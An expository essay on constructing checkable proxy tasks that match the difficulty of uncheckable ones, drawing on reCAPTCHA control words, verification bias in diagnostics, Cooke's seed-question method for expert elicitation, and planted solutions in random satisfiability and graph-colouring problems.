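# Building checkable tasks that are as hard as the ones nobody can check

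## Why checkable tasks are built, and what a match means

People often rely on answers they cannot check. A patient takes a diagnosis on trust, and more and more people ask AI systems questions they could not have answered themselves. One way to judge the source of such answers is to give it tasks with known answers and count how often it gets them right. The count is useful only if those tasks are about as hard for the source as the ones nobody can check. Statisticians, physicists, software testers and AI researchers have all built tasks for this purpose, and all have had to argue that their tasks are similar enough to the ones nobody can check.

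A very large example used CAPTCHAs, the tests that ask website visitors to type distorted text to keep out automated programs. In 2008 von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA*, described a version that also used the typing to help transcribe scanned books and newspapers. It showed each visitor two words in random order, without marking which was which. One was a control word, whose spelling the system had on file. The other was a scanned word that optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns images of pages into text, had failed to identify. If a visitor typed the control word correctly, the system let them through and stored their other answer as a plausible guess at the unknown word.

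Each control word had started as an unknown word. Two OCR programs read every page, and the system showed visitors any word that the programs read differently or that wasn't in an English dictionary. If the first three visitors typed the same thing, and neither program had produced that spelling, the word became a control word for later visitors. Because the control words came from the same faded pages and the same scanning as the unknown ones, and the system then distorted both further, success on a control word was decent evidence about a visitor's answer to the unknown one.

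The control words still did not fully resemble the unknown words. They were easier for people than the worst of the unknown words, because a word became a control word only if its first three readers agreed on it, and the system threw out any word that six visitors rejected before a spelling had emerged. They were also harder for machines than most of the unknown words. About 68% of the words needed only two human answers, because those two agreed with each other and with one of the OCR programs, and these words never became control words.

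In this case the researchers could test the outcome, because blurred words can be checked, though doing so is expensive. Two professionals transcribed 50 articles from the New York Times archive by hand. The system got 99.1% of the 24,080 words right, compared with 83.5% for a standard OCR program. The system's figure slightly overstates the visitors' accuracy, because it includes every word in the articles, and visitors never saw most of them. But if visitors saw a quarter of the words, roughly the share for a typical book, and all 216 errors were in those words, accuracy on them would still be about 96%.

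The scheme also relied on visitors taking equal care over both words. According to Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009), a group rigging a *Time* magazine poll wrote rules for guessing which word was the control and typed only that one. reCAPTCHA's chief engineer replied, however, that people do only "a so-so job" of guessing the control.

This case illustrates most of the terms needed for other cases. A *target task*, such as the unknown word, is a task whose answer people need but cannot currently check. A *proxy task*, such as the control word, has a checkable answer and was built or chosen to resemble a target task. The *answer key* is the set of answers used to grade the proxy tasks. A *match* is the claim that a source, human or machine, is as likely to be right on the target tasks as on the proxy tasks.

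*Difficulty* means how likely a given solver is to fail a task, so it depends on the solver as well as the task. Both OCR programs had failed on every control word, yet people passed 96.1% of the challenges. The pass rate also varied among people. It was 97.1% to 97.4% for visitors from English-speaking countries and 92.6% to 96.9% for visitors from elsewhere. A claim that two sets of tasks are equally hard is incomplete unless we specify the solver, because questions that are equally hard for graduate students may not be equally hard for a language model.

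All testing uses stand-ins to some degree. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks, or standard test sets, as proxies for real-world performance, which researchers need because they cannot try a system on every input it will meet. Somebody could usually grade the system's answer to any one of those untried inputs if it mattered enough, but nobody can grade its answer to a target task, for reasons that vary a good deal.

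### What keeps a task from being checked

Sometimes no expert knows the answer to a task, as with an open problem in mathematics. Other tasks can be checked, but checking all of them costs too much. A biopsy will show whether a man has prostate cancer, but Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* that invasive or expensive tests can be impractical or unethical to perform on a whole population. If expense is the only obstacle, someone building proxies can pay to check a few of the target tasks, which isn't possible when no expert knows the answer.

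Other answers depend on future events. Nobody can grade a forecast, or a strategy memo that relies on forecasts, on the day it is written, but grading it may be easy six months later.

Expert disagreement is more awkward because it can mean two things. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) separates tasks that extra context would settle, such as medical diagnosis, where more tests can help, from tasks whose correct answer depends on taste and has no fixed value, such as creative writing. Two doctors who disagree over a scan are disagreeing about a fact, and a proxy task can stand in for that. But if critics disagree over a poem, there may be no correct answer for a source to give, and a match then means nothing until somebody sets a standard, such as the verdict of a particular panel. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists the properties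 that make a task easy to train an AI system on, and the first is agreement on what counts as a good solution. Speed and low cost of checking come later in the list and are no use without that agreement.

Finally, a test can be dangerous. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, written for colleagues on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a drug to patients is the most informative way to test it, but a failed drug can kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not show how it affects patients. The note is mainly about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The direct test of a method meant for a system far more capable than humans would be to build the system and see what happens.

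A task can also move between these categories, or seem to. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how twelve models spanning three years attempted the same research-reproduction task. The oldest models failed so badly that their work contained nothing any grading scheme could have scored. Anyone looking only at those models would have classed the task as uncheckable.

### The condition a match needs

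The variable x stands for all the recorded features of a task, including its subject, its length, and how hard experts rated it. A match then requires the following to hold.

P(correct | unchecked, x) = P(correct | checked, x)

In words, among tasks that look the same on paper, the source should be right as often on those nobody checked as on those somebody did. People want to know the left-hand side, the source's accuracy on unchecked tasks, but cannot observe it, while anyone with the answer key can calculate the right-hand side, its accuracy on checked ones.

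Medical statisticians use a condition of the same form, which Day and colleagues write as Pr(D | Q) = Pr(D | Q, V = 1). D is whether a patient has the disease, Q is the patient's screening results, and V = 1 means the patient had the definitive test. If the disease is cancer and the test is a biopsy, the condition means that patients with the same screening results are equally likely to have cancer whether or not they had the biopsy.

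The underlying assumption is *exchangeability*, which here means that it makes no difference to judging accuracy which tasks happened to be checked. The term comes from probability theory, where it describes a sequence whose probabilities stay the same under any reordering. *The Role of Exchangeability in Causal Inference* (2020) credits Lindley and Novick with first suggesting a connection between exchangeability and causal inference, in 1981.

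In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Miguel Hernán and James Robins use a mix-up to explain how groups are compared. Researchers toss a coin for each person to form a white group and a grey group. They plan to treat the white group, but their assistants treat the grey group instead. Because a coin formed the groups, the result is the same either way, and 30% of the treated die compared with 60% of the untreated. The corresponding question for proxy tasks is whether the score would have been the same, chance aside, if the checker could have graded the uncheckable tasks instead.

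Exchangeability can also hold within categories when it fails overall. In another example from *Causal Inference*, doctors give heart transplants to a randomly chosen 75% of patients in critical condition and 50% of the rest. The treated patients are sicker on average than the untreated, so a direct comparison of the two groups is unfair. The comparison is fair among the critical patients alone, and among the others alone. In the match condition, x plays the same role as the patients' condition does here. Checked and unchecked tasks may differ by any amount overall, provided that those with the same x do not differ in some further way related to accuracy.

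Random selection makes exchangeability safe to assume, but people who build proxy tasks mostly cannot select at random. They can when checking is possible but expensive. For example, Day and colleagues relay the advice to give the definitive test to a random share of the patients who screen negative. Random selection does not help with open conjectures, because nobody can grade the ones selected.

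### A worked example

Suppose a source is right on 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. Most questions that somebody could check are easy, while most target questions are hard.

| | Share of checked questions | Share of target questions | Source's accuracy | Weight per checked question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 84% | 20% | 98% | 0.24 |
| Hard | 16% | 80% | 60% | 5 |

On the checked questions, the source's accuracy is 0.84 × 0.98 + 0.16 × 0.60, or about 92%. On the targets, it is 0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.60, or about 68%. Its accuracy on each kind of question is the same in both sets, so the whole 24-point gap comes from the different mix of questions.

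The match condition holds here if x includes the label "easy" or "hard", since the source is right on 60% of hard questions whether or not anyone checks them. If nobody recorded difficulty, x doesn't distinguish hard questions from easy ones, and the condition fails by those same 24 points. Meeting the condition therefore depends largely on having some way to measure difficulty without grading the answers.

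With the labels, we can correct the score by weighting the checked questions. Each question's weight is its kind's share of the targets divided by that kind's share of the checked questions. A hard question counts 0.80/0.16 = 5 times, and an easy one counts 0.20/0.84, or about 0.24 times. The weighted score is 68%, and calculating it doesn't require grading any target questions. Statisticians call this kind of difference between the two sets covariate shift, which *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) defines as the case where the chance of each answer given the features stays fixed while the mix of features changes.

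Reweighting works only if some of the checked questions are hard. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that the general method requires every case in the target set to have had some chance of turning up in the source data. If all the checked questions had been easy, the score would have been 98%, and the weight for hard questions would have been undefined, because calculating it would have meant dividing 0.80 by zero.

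A few hard questions are better than none, but the estimate then depends heavily on each of them. With 100 checked questions, 16 of them hard, changing the result on one hard question moves the estimate by five points, compared with about a quarter of a point for an easy one. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses moving the weights part of the way back towards 1, which makes the estimate less variable but leaves some of the bias. How far to move them depends on features of the problem that the analyst does not know.

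In medicine, the same problem is called verification bias, and it arises when mainly the patients who screen positive get the definitive test. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 screened patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among biopsied patients alone, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers detected and 50 missed, so the scan really detects 57%.

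That correction depends on five people. With two cancers among the 40 instead of five, the corrected figure would have been 77%, and with one, 87%. The same problem appears in published work. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a human papillomavirus test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, because none of the women who tested negative and then had the definitive examination were found to have disease. One such woman with disease would have lowered the figure to 70%. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found the underlying bias in 54% of them.

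More hard questions would fix that instability, but they would not help if being checkable itself affects accuracy, for instance because a model has already seen the answers that people can look up. Suppose the source is right on 60% of the hard questions somebody can check and on only 40% of the hard questions nobody can. Its true accuracy on the targets is then about 52%, but the reweighted score is still 68%. Every ten points of difference between the two kinds of hard question lowers accuracy on the targets by eight points, and grading more answers will not reveal it, because the graded answers look the same with or without the difference.

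The prostate study that Day and colleagues analysed contains a small example of this. Of 221 men who were negative on all three screening tests, one had a biopsy, because a computer reading of his scan had flagged a lesion. One man is a poor basis for estimating the cancer rate among the other 220, and he had the biopsy for a reason that does not appear in the three test results.

When the data cannot settle whether a proxy is close enough, people have to rely on argument, and they can disagree without either side being in error. The sociologist Harry Collins described such a dispute in *Changing Order* (1985). Joseph Weber and his critics calibrated their gravitational-wave detectors with electrostatic pulses of known strength. Collins observed that one could dispute whether such a pulse mimics a gravitational wave at all, and that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the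 calibration. The philosopher Allan Franklin rejected this account.

### Four ways to build a proxy task

Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on experiments at OpenAI, framed the problem for AI as answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, without access to the true labels. Researchers had mostly coped by running something and watching the outcome, or by paying a better-qualified person for better labels. Leike expected both methods to stop working eventually, since many questions have no outcome anyone can safely observe and there will be no better-qualified person left to pay. According to another talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to judge unaided, and have some ground truth. A task that is too hard for people to judge seldom comes with an answer key,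 so the builder has to obtain one.

One strategy is to plant the answer by fixing the solution or inserting the error first, so that the builder knows what a correct response looks like. Another is to have someone with more expertise or an unpublished result supply the answer and keep it from the source under test. A builder can also do without an answer in advance by choosing problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. The last strategy is to grade the source's answers later, once events or further research reveal the correct ones.

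## Seed questions: testing human experts before trusting their estimates

Engineers faced this problem with human experts long before it arose with AI. A safety regulator may need to know how often a component will fail under conditions that have never occurred, and can only ask specialists, who may be wrong. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened its procedure for collecting such estimates to scientific review and found that its experts disagreed widely (Colson and Cooke, *Expert Elicitation*, 2018).

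Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts first. In his method, called the classical model and set out in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, each expert answers the target questions and a set of *seed questions*. *Elicitation in the Classical Model* (Quigley, Colson and colleagues, 2018) defines these as items from the experts' own field whose true values the analyst knows or will know but the experts do not. The seeds are proxy tasks, and the analyst weights each expert's target estimates by that expert's results on them. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) lists applications including volcanic hazards around Vesuvius, underground cast-iron gas lines, errors by flight crews and sea-level rise from melting ice sheets.

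One of these studies examined how much invasive species had harmed the North American Great Lakes. The species arrived on ships after the opening of the St. Lawrence Seaway, which lets ocean-going vessels into the lakes. Before federal agencies published their figures for 2006, nine experts answered 13 seed questions about that year, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed. They also answered 41 target questions, some about the same quantities in 2025 and others about what the quantities would have been if the Seaway had never opened.

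### How the scoring works

For every question, an expert gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of lying below the first, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. These numbers, called quantiles, divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions the true values should fall into the intervals in the shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts the actual shares, s, over N seed questions and measures how far they are from p:

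2N·I(s; p) = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

If an expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, this statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the four shares must add up to one and only three can vary freely. The *calibration score* is the chance of getting a statistic at least this large under these conditions. A score near 1 means the data fit the expert's probabilities well, and a score near 0 means they fit badly.

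Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and the true values fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 across the four intervals. Then I(s; p) = 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45), or about 0.311. Multiplying by 20 gives a statistic of about 6.2, which corresponds to a score of about 0.10. The table compares this expert with one who did better and one who did worse.

| True values in each interval | Misses of the 90% range | Statistic | Calibration score |
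|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 of 10 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 of 10 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

With ten seeds, 0.83 is the highest possible score, because half a seed cannot fall into an interval.

These scores are less precise than they look. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, show by simulation that the chi-square curve fits well with 100 seeds and badly with ten. For the expert in the middle row, adding up the probability of every result at least as bad gives about 0.06 instead of 0.10. The paper also describes two experts who gave identical ranges on ten seeds and differed only in four medians. The expert whose four medians were exactly right scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the method counts a true value equal to the median as lying below it. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into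 differences between scores that are all comfortably above 0.05. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (2024) introduces an accuracy test that uses an exact distribution.

Experts could protect their calibration scores by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an *information score*. For each question this is Σ fᵢ ln(fᵢ / rᵢ), where fᵢ is the probability the expert put on an interval and rᵢ is the share of the plausible range that the interval takes up. If the answer is a percentage, quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, while 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. The analyst averages this over the questions and calculates each expert's weight:

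weight ∝ calibration × information, if calibration is at least α; otherwise 0

The analyst chooses the cut-off α that gives the weighted mix of experts the best combined score on the seed questions. This score is the product of calibration and information. Calibration affects it far more, because information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

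In the Great Lakes study, the best calibration score was 0.45 and the worst was below one in a hundred million. Only two of the nine experts received any weight. Their combined estimates scored 0.93, compared with 0.044 when all nine experts were weighted equally. Low scores are common among specialists. Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of about 320 experts in 33 studies scored above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Having experts rate each other is not a good replacement for seed questions. In the few studies that tried it, the ratings matched seniority and publications more closely than they matched performance.

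### Choosing the seeds

All this works only if people who do well on the seed questions also do well on the target questions. Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how close their subject is to that of the target questions and by whether the true value exists yet.

| | Prediction: the true value comes out after the test | Retrodiction: the true value is on record, but the experts do not know it |
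|---|---|---|
| Same field as the targets | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Adjacent field | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

In Hanea and Nane's example of the best kind of seed question, experts estimate in November 2019 what share of European children went unvaccinated in 2015–2018, a month before the World Health Organization publishes the figure. The target is the same share in 2030. A small change in the target can turn same-field seeds into adjacent ones. Confidential reports on past Salmonella outbreaks in certain Dutch provinces give seeds from the same field if the target is the number of infections there, but Hanea and Nane say those seeds could count as adjacent if the target is the national number. Sometimes adjacent seeds are the closest available. For a parasite that had only just appeared in one species of oyster, analysts used seeds about the same parasite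 in a different oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

General knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, make poor seeds. Experts do no better on them than other people, and their results do not predict how well they will do on questions in their field. Hanea and Nane want seeds in exactly the same format as the targets, citing two studies in which people who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. They also want seeds that, like the targets, make experts combine several sources of uncertainty rather than recall a fact.

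Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 targets, though they say this number comes from experience, not from studies of how experts tire. They also warn analysts to keep the seeds' answers out of the background reading. Some analysts mix seeds and targets in random order. Experts can often recognize a seed that asks about the past, but one that asks for a prediction looks like a target, much as reCAPTCHA's control words looked like its unknown ones.

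### Does performance on the seeds carry over?

The Great Lakes mix scored 0.93 on the same 13 seed questions used to set its weights, so a high score was to be expected. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method does on questions not used to set the weights, and whether it gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each question.

The model guarantees only that experts maximise their expected scores in the long run, over many seed questions, by stating what they believe. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that rewarding honest answers to single questions is a different goal from finding well-calibrated experts. He compared two imaginary forecasters who each gave 1,000 probabilities of rain. For the first, it rained on 5% of the days given a 5% chance, 15% of the days given a 15% chance, and so on. For the second, it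 never rained on days given less than 50% and always rained on days given more. The quadratic score, a standard score for individual forecasts, ranks the second forecaster higher, which Cooke presents as a fault in that score. But a farmer would surely hire the second forecaster, who could always tell which days would be wet. The calibration score measures whether stated probabilities match frequencies, and users often want more than that from a forecast.

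To test the weights on new questions, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen by luck about one time in five.

Cooke objected that testing performance weights by removing one seed question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads half the time. The two experts deserve equal weight, which gives a combined forecast of 50%. If we remove one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight on the remaining tosses, so the combined forecast gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. If we remove a head instead, the forecast gives that head only 32%. Over ten tosses, the probability the weighted forecasts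 give to the results is (0.32/0.50)¹⁰, or about 0.01, times the probability under equal weights.

In 13 studies with at least 16 seeds each, Cooke instead split the seeds in half and used each half to set weights for predicting the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of doing this well by luck at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins; for 20 or more it is 0.0047. Even 0.0047 overstates the evidence, because it treats the comparisons as independent, and the two within each study used the same experts and seeds.

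Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, in *The effect of the number of seed variables* (2014), tried every way of dividing the seeds in 62 studies and found that performance weights did better in 45. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), applied a corrected version of the same code to 33 newer studies. When 80% of the seeds set the weights and the other 20% tested them, performance weights did better in 26 studies. When the two collections were combined without the overlap and the results averaged over all sizes of split, performance weights did better in 54 of 73 studies. Lin and Cheng had earlier found a significant advantage in an analysis of 28 studies but none in an analysis of 40, although Colson and Cooke report large differences between that work's figures and those from the standard software.

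The weighted mix's margin over the equal mix is less impressive than its number of wins. In the 33 newer studies, its combined score was typically 3.36 times that of the equal mix on the seeds used to set the weights, and 1.44 times on held-out seeds. The Great Lakes panel's ratio fell from more than ten to 1.02, partly because two or three held-out seeds cannot separate good and bad mixes as sharply as 13 can. The seven studies in which equal weights won include those on ice sheets, Icelandic eruptions and Vesuvius.

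The advantage also came from narrower ranges rather than better calibration. With 80% of the seeds setting the weights, the weighted mix had about twice the information of the equal mix, but its calibration score on the held-out seeds was only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider that a small loss, since calibration scores within a panel can differ by a factor of 10,000. But someone who mainly wants to know whether a stated 90% range is right 90% of the time learns little from these results.

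*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined single best guesses, using data on 530 experts and 580 seed questions. The baseline combined the experts' medians with equal weights. Combining their whole distributions with equal weights, and then taking the median, improved on this by 46%, and adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain came from using the whole distributions, which requires no seed questions.

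### What splitting the seeds cannot test

Splitting the seeds at random makes the two halves exchangeable with each other, but it doesn't make either half exchangeable with the targets, because the held-out questions are still seeds. Suppose the Great Lakes experts' 90% ranges contained the truth for 90% of the quantities that agencies publish, but for only half of the quantities in a world without the Seaway. Every possible split of the 13 seeds would point to 90%. Such a gap could arise because an expert can know how much fish catches vary from year to year without knowing what the lakes would be like without invasive species.

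Only the true values of the targets could show this, and analysts rarely get them. Colson and Cooke report that observations of the targets later became available in two of the 45 older studies and in none of the 33 newer ones. The Great Lakes estimates for 2025 could now become bridging cases, which would be a stronger test than any split, but the estimates for lakes without the Seaway never can. For those, the match depends on arguing that the seeds call for the same knowledge, and Colson and Cooke accept that reviewers who aren't convinced will reject the weights.

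The seeds can also be too similar. The Great Lakes seeds all concerned a single year, so one unusual fishing season could have affected several answers at once. The chi-square calculation would then have counted one misjudgement several times. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for dependent seeds.

### Seed questions for language models

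*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies the method to AI, using seed questions to weight the answers of several language models. Majority voting and equal averaging did well when all the models were strong, but became fragile when the panel included unreliable ones. Cooke-style weights helped most when a model was unreliable only in certain subjects, because seeds from each subject let the method discount the model's answers in those subjects and keep its answers in others. The weights could also distinguish between models that were right equally often but assigned very different probabilities to the right answers. A small set of seeds was useful, though more seeds made the weights for each subject steadier.

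*Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models in place of the human panel in the Delphi method, where experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing each other's reasoning. The paper reports accurate and calibrated estimates on three benchmarks and three reproduced studies of human experts. The benchmarks serve as seed questions. Agreement with a human panel would be weaker evidence, because most human experts score badly on seed questions themselves.

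Hanea and Nane call 100 seed questions infeasible for people, but a model can answer thousands because it doesn't get tired. If the true answers to 100 seeds fell into the four intervals 20, 30, 30 and 20 times, the same proportions as in the worked example, the statistic would be 62 and the calibration score practically zero, clearly showing that the ranges were too narrow.

Suitable seed questions are harder to find for models, however. Retrodictions work for people because few have memorised the records, but a model may have trained on the report that contains the answer. The population of Venice is an even worse seed question for a model than for a volcanologist, because the model will probably get it right.

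## Planted solutions in random logic and colouring problems

Whether seed questions resemble the targets is a matter of judgement, because nobody knows exactly how either set of questions arose. But some target problems in computer science come from a known algorithm. Researchers can then calculate whether a set of proxy tasks matches these targets, and in a few cases mathematicians have proved that it does.

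The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. A formula is a list of clauses about variables that can each be true or false. In 3-SAT, every clause joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or", as in "x or not-y or z", and holds if at least one literal is true. Solving the formula means finding values for the variables that make every clause hold. To generate a random formula, a program picks three variables for each clause and flips a coin to decide whether to negate each one. Large random formulas almost always have a solution below about 4.25 clauses per variable and almost never have one above that. The hardest formulas lie near this boundary.

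Anyone can check a proposed solution by reading through the clauses. But many good solvers cannot prove that no solution exists, so when one gives up near the boundary, nobody knows whether it missed a solution or there was none to find. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore explain in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* that researchers usually dealt with this by running an exhaustive solver first and keeping only the formulas with solutions, which limited them to formulas the exhaustive solver could handle. The larger formulas are the target tasks here, and nobody can check an answer of "no solution found" for them.

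To plant a solution in a logic formula, the builder first chooses values for all the variables, then draws random clauses and throws away any that those values make false. The chosen values satisfy the finished formula, so a solver that finds no solution has failed. Builders can plant a colouring of a network in the same way, or plant mistakes to test whoever is looking for errors. According to *The condensation phase transition in random graph coloring* (2014), nobody knows an efficient way to find a valid colouring of a random network near the limit of what is colourable, while a builder can plant one with very little computation.

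However, discarding clauses changes the formula. If the remaining clauses reveal the solution, planted formulas will be easier than unplanted ones, and solvers' scores on them will overstate how well they do on unplanted formulas.

### How the clauses give a solution away

The planted solution can make the three literals of a clause true or false in eight patterns. The obvious way to plant is to exclude only the pattern in which all three are false and draw the other seven equally often. Any given literal is true in four of those seven patterns, so each time a variable appears, it has a 4/7 chance of appearing in the form that the planted solution makes true. Near the boundary each variable appears about 13 times, and setting each one so that its more common form is true gives the planted value for about 70% of the variables.

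*Hiding solutions in random satisfiability problems* (Barthel, Hartmann and colleagues, 2002) measured how much this helps WalkSAT, a solver that starts from random values and keeps changing one variable at a time. WalkSAT's solving time grew only as N^1.58, where N is the number of variables, and it easily solved formulas with 10,000 variables.

We can remove this bias by also excluding the pattern in which all three literals are true. Each literal is then true in three of the six remaining patterns. Pairs of literals still reveal some information about the planted solution, because two literals have the same truth value in only two of the six patterns, compared with half the time in an unplanted formula. WalkSAT was slower on these formulas than before, but its running time grew as N^2.3, which is still manageable.

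Keeping only the patterns with an odd number of true literals balances the pairs too. There are four such patterns, one with three true literals and three with one. Each literal is true in two of them, and each pair agrees in two. WalkSAT now takes exponential time. Unfortunately, if we write true as 1 and false as 0, every clause requires three numbers to have an odd sum. The whole formula is then a set of linear equations, and Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, solves it in about N³ steps.

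Barthel and colleagues remedied this by mixing in some clauses with two true literals. The builder could draw the all-true pattern 20% of the time, each pattern with one true literal 23.3% of the time, and each pattern with two true literals 3.3% of the time. Each literal is still true half the time, and any two literals in a clause agree 47% of the time. One clause in ten now breaks the odd-sum rule, and because the solver can't identify which ones do, elimination no longer works.

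| True literals allowed in a clause | A given literal is true | Two given literals agree | Growth in solving time near its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, two or three | 4/7 | 3/7 | N^1.58 |
| One or two | 1/2 | 1/3 | N^2.3 |
| One or three | 1/2 | 1/2 | Exponential for WalkSAT, N³ for elimination |
| Mostly one or three, sometimes two | 1/2 | 0.47 | Exponential |
| Any number (no planting) | 1/2 | 1/2 | Exponential |

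Below the boundary, where unplanted formulas have solutions, Barthel and colleagues found that mixed formulas took as long to solve as unplanted ones, apart from effects of small size. This is a match in the sense used here, though it rests on an experiment rather than a proof.

### The same formulas with different solvers

A bias in the clauses makes a formula easier only for a solver that responds to it. Achlioptas and colleagues tested this with the six-pattern formulas, which always have a second solution because reversing every value in the planted one also satisfies every clause. They expected the biases toward the two opposite solutions to cancel out. They used four solvers to compare these formulas with formulas that had a single planted solution and formulas that had no planted solution.

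The pulls did cancel for WalkSAT. With 10,000 variables and fewer clauses than the boundary, its running times on doubly planted and unplanted formulas were indistinguishable, while singly planted formulas were much easier. The doubly planted formulas also became easy when the researchers started WalkSAT from values that agreed with one of the planted solutions on 75% of the variables.

zChaff, an exhaustive solver, needed between a hundred and a hundred thousand times fewer branching decisions on singly planted formulas than on the others. Satz, another exhaustive solver, found all three kinds about equally hard. It always tries "false" before "true", so it gains nothing from a bias towards the planted values. Someone who had tested only Satz would have concluded that the simplest kind of planting works perfectly well.

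At the boundary, WalkSAT's running times on doubly planted and unplanted formulas grew at similar rates up to 2,000 variables. But according to Barthel and colleagues, the time grows polynomially for doubly planted formulas and exponentially for unplanted ones. If so, the times must eventually diverge, and a match at the sizes tested may not hold for the larger formulas that nobody can check.

*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes three solvers specialised for random planted formulas with three literals per clause. The best one looks for the kinds of bias described above, using patterns in pairs of signs at some clause densities and in triples at another. It solved 64 of 66 test formulas, compared with 60 for the baseline. The other two solved 57 and 54, so specialising did not always help. The best solver's four extra successes are poor evidence of how well it would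 do on unplanted formulas, which have no planted bias to find.

### Quiet planting

Krzakala and Zdeborová's *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) showed that for some problems the obvious way of planting a solution leaves almost no trace. Its main example was graph colouring, where the solver must give each point in a network one of q colours so that no two linked points share a colour. To plant a solution, the builder colours the points at random and then adds random links between points of different colours. Krzakala and Zdeborová ran a solver on planted and unplanted networks of 100,000 points with five colours and saw no difference in difficulty in the range where unplanted networks can be coloured.

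Planting produces problems with many solutions more often than problems with few. A problem with 1,000 solutions can arise from any of 1,000 planted choices, so it turns up 100 times as often as a problem with ten. Suppose 90% of unplanted problems have ten solutions and 10% have 1,000. Among planted problems, about 92% will have 1,000. If all the unplanted problems had roughly the same number of solutions, planting would hardly change the mix.

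The formal condition compares two averages. If Z is the number of solutions and N the number of variables, it is

log E[Z] = E[log(Z + 1)] + o(N)

where E is the average over unplanted problems and o(N) is an error that becomes negligible compared with N. Divided by N, the left side is the *annealed entropy* and the right side the *quenched entropy*. (Adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined for problems with no solution.) A few problems with huge numbers of solutions raise the left side much more than the right. In the example, the average of Z is 109, whose base-10 logarithm is about 2.0, but the average logarithm is only about 1.2.

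Zdeborová and Krzakala (2009), in *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, argue that when the two entropies are equal and log Z is rarely far from its average, the planted and unplanted problems are *asymptotically equivalent*. This means that any property that holds for all but an exponentially small share of large problems of one kind also holds for all but an exponentially small share of the other. They call such planting *quiet*.

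In a locked problem, changing any single variable in a solution breaks a constraint. In one such problem, every constraint covers four variables and requires exactly two to be true. Its difficulty depends on the average number of constraints per variable.

| Constraints per variable | Unplanted problems | Planted problems |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.51 | Many solutions, easy to find | Many solutions, easy to find |
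| 2.51 to 2.83 | Many solutions, hard to find | Many solutions, hard to find |
| 2.83 to 3.43 | No solutions | One pair of opposite solutions, hard to find |
| Above 3.43 | No solutions | One pair of opposite solutions, easy to find |

As constraints are added, planted problems go from easy to hard and back to easy. They become easy again because each constraint carries a little information about the planted solution, and this information adds up. The same happens in colouring. Knowing one point's colour tells us only that its neighbour has a different one, so with five colours the information shrinks to a quarter across each link. The information from a point's neighbours outweighs the noise only if the number of neighbours times (1/4)² is more than 1, so planted five-colourings become easy above 16 links per point. For q colours the threshold is (q − 1)². With three colours the threshold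 is so low that planted problems are never hard, which makes them useless as stand-ins for hard ones.

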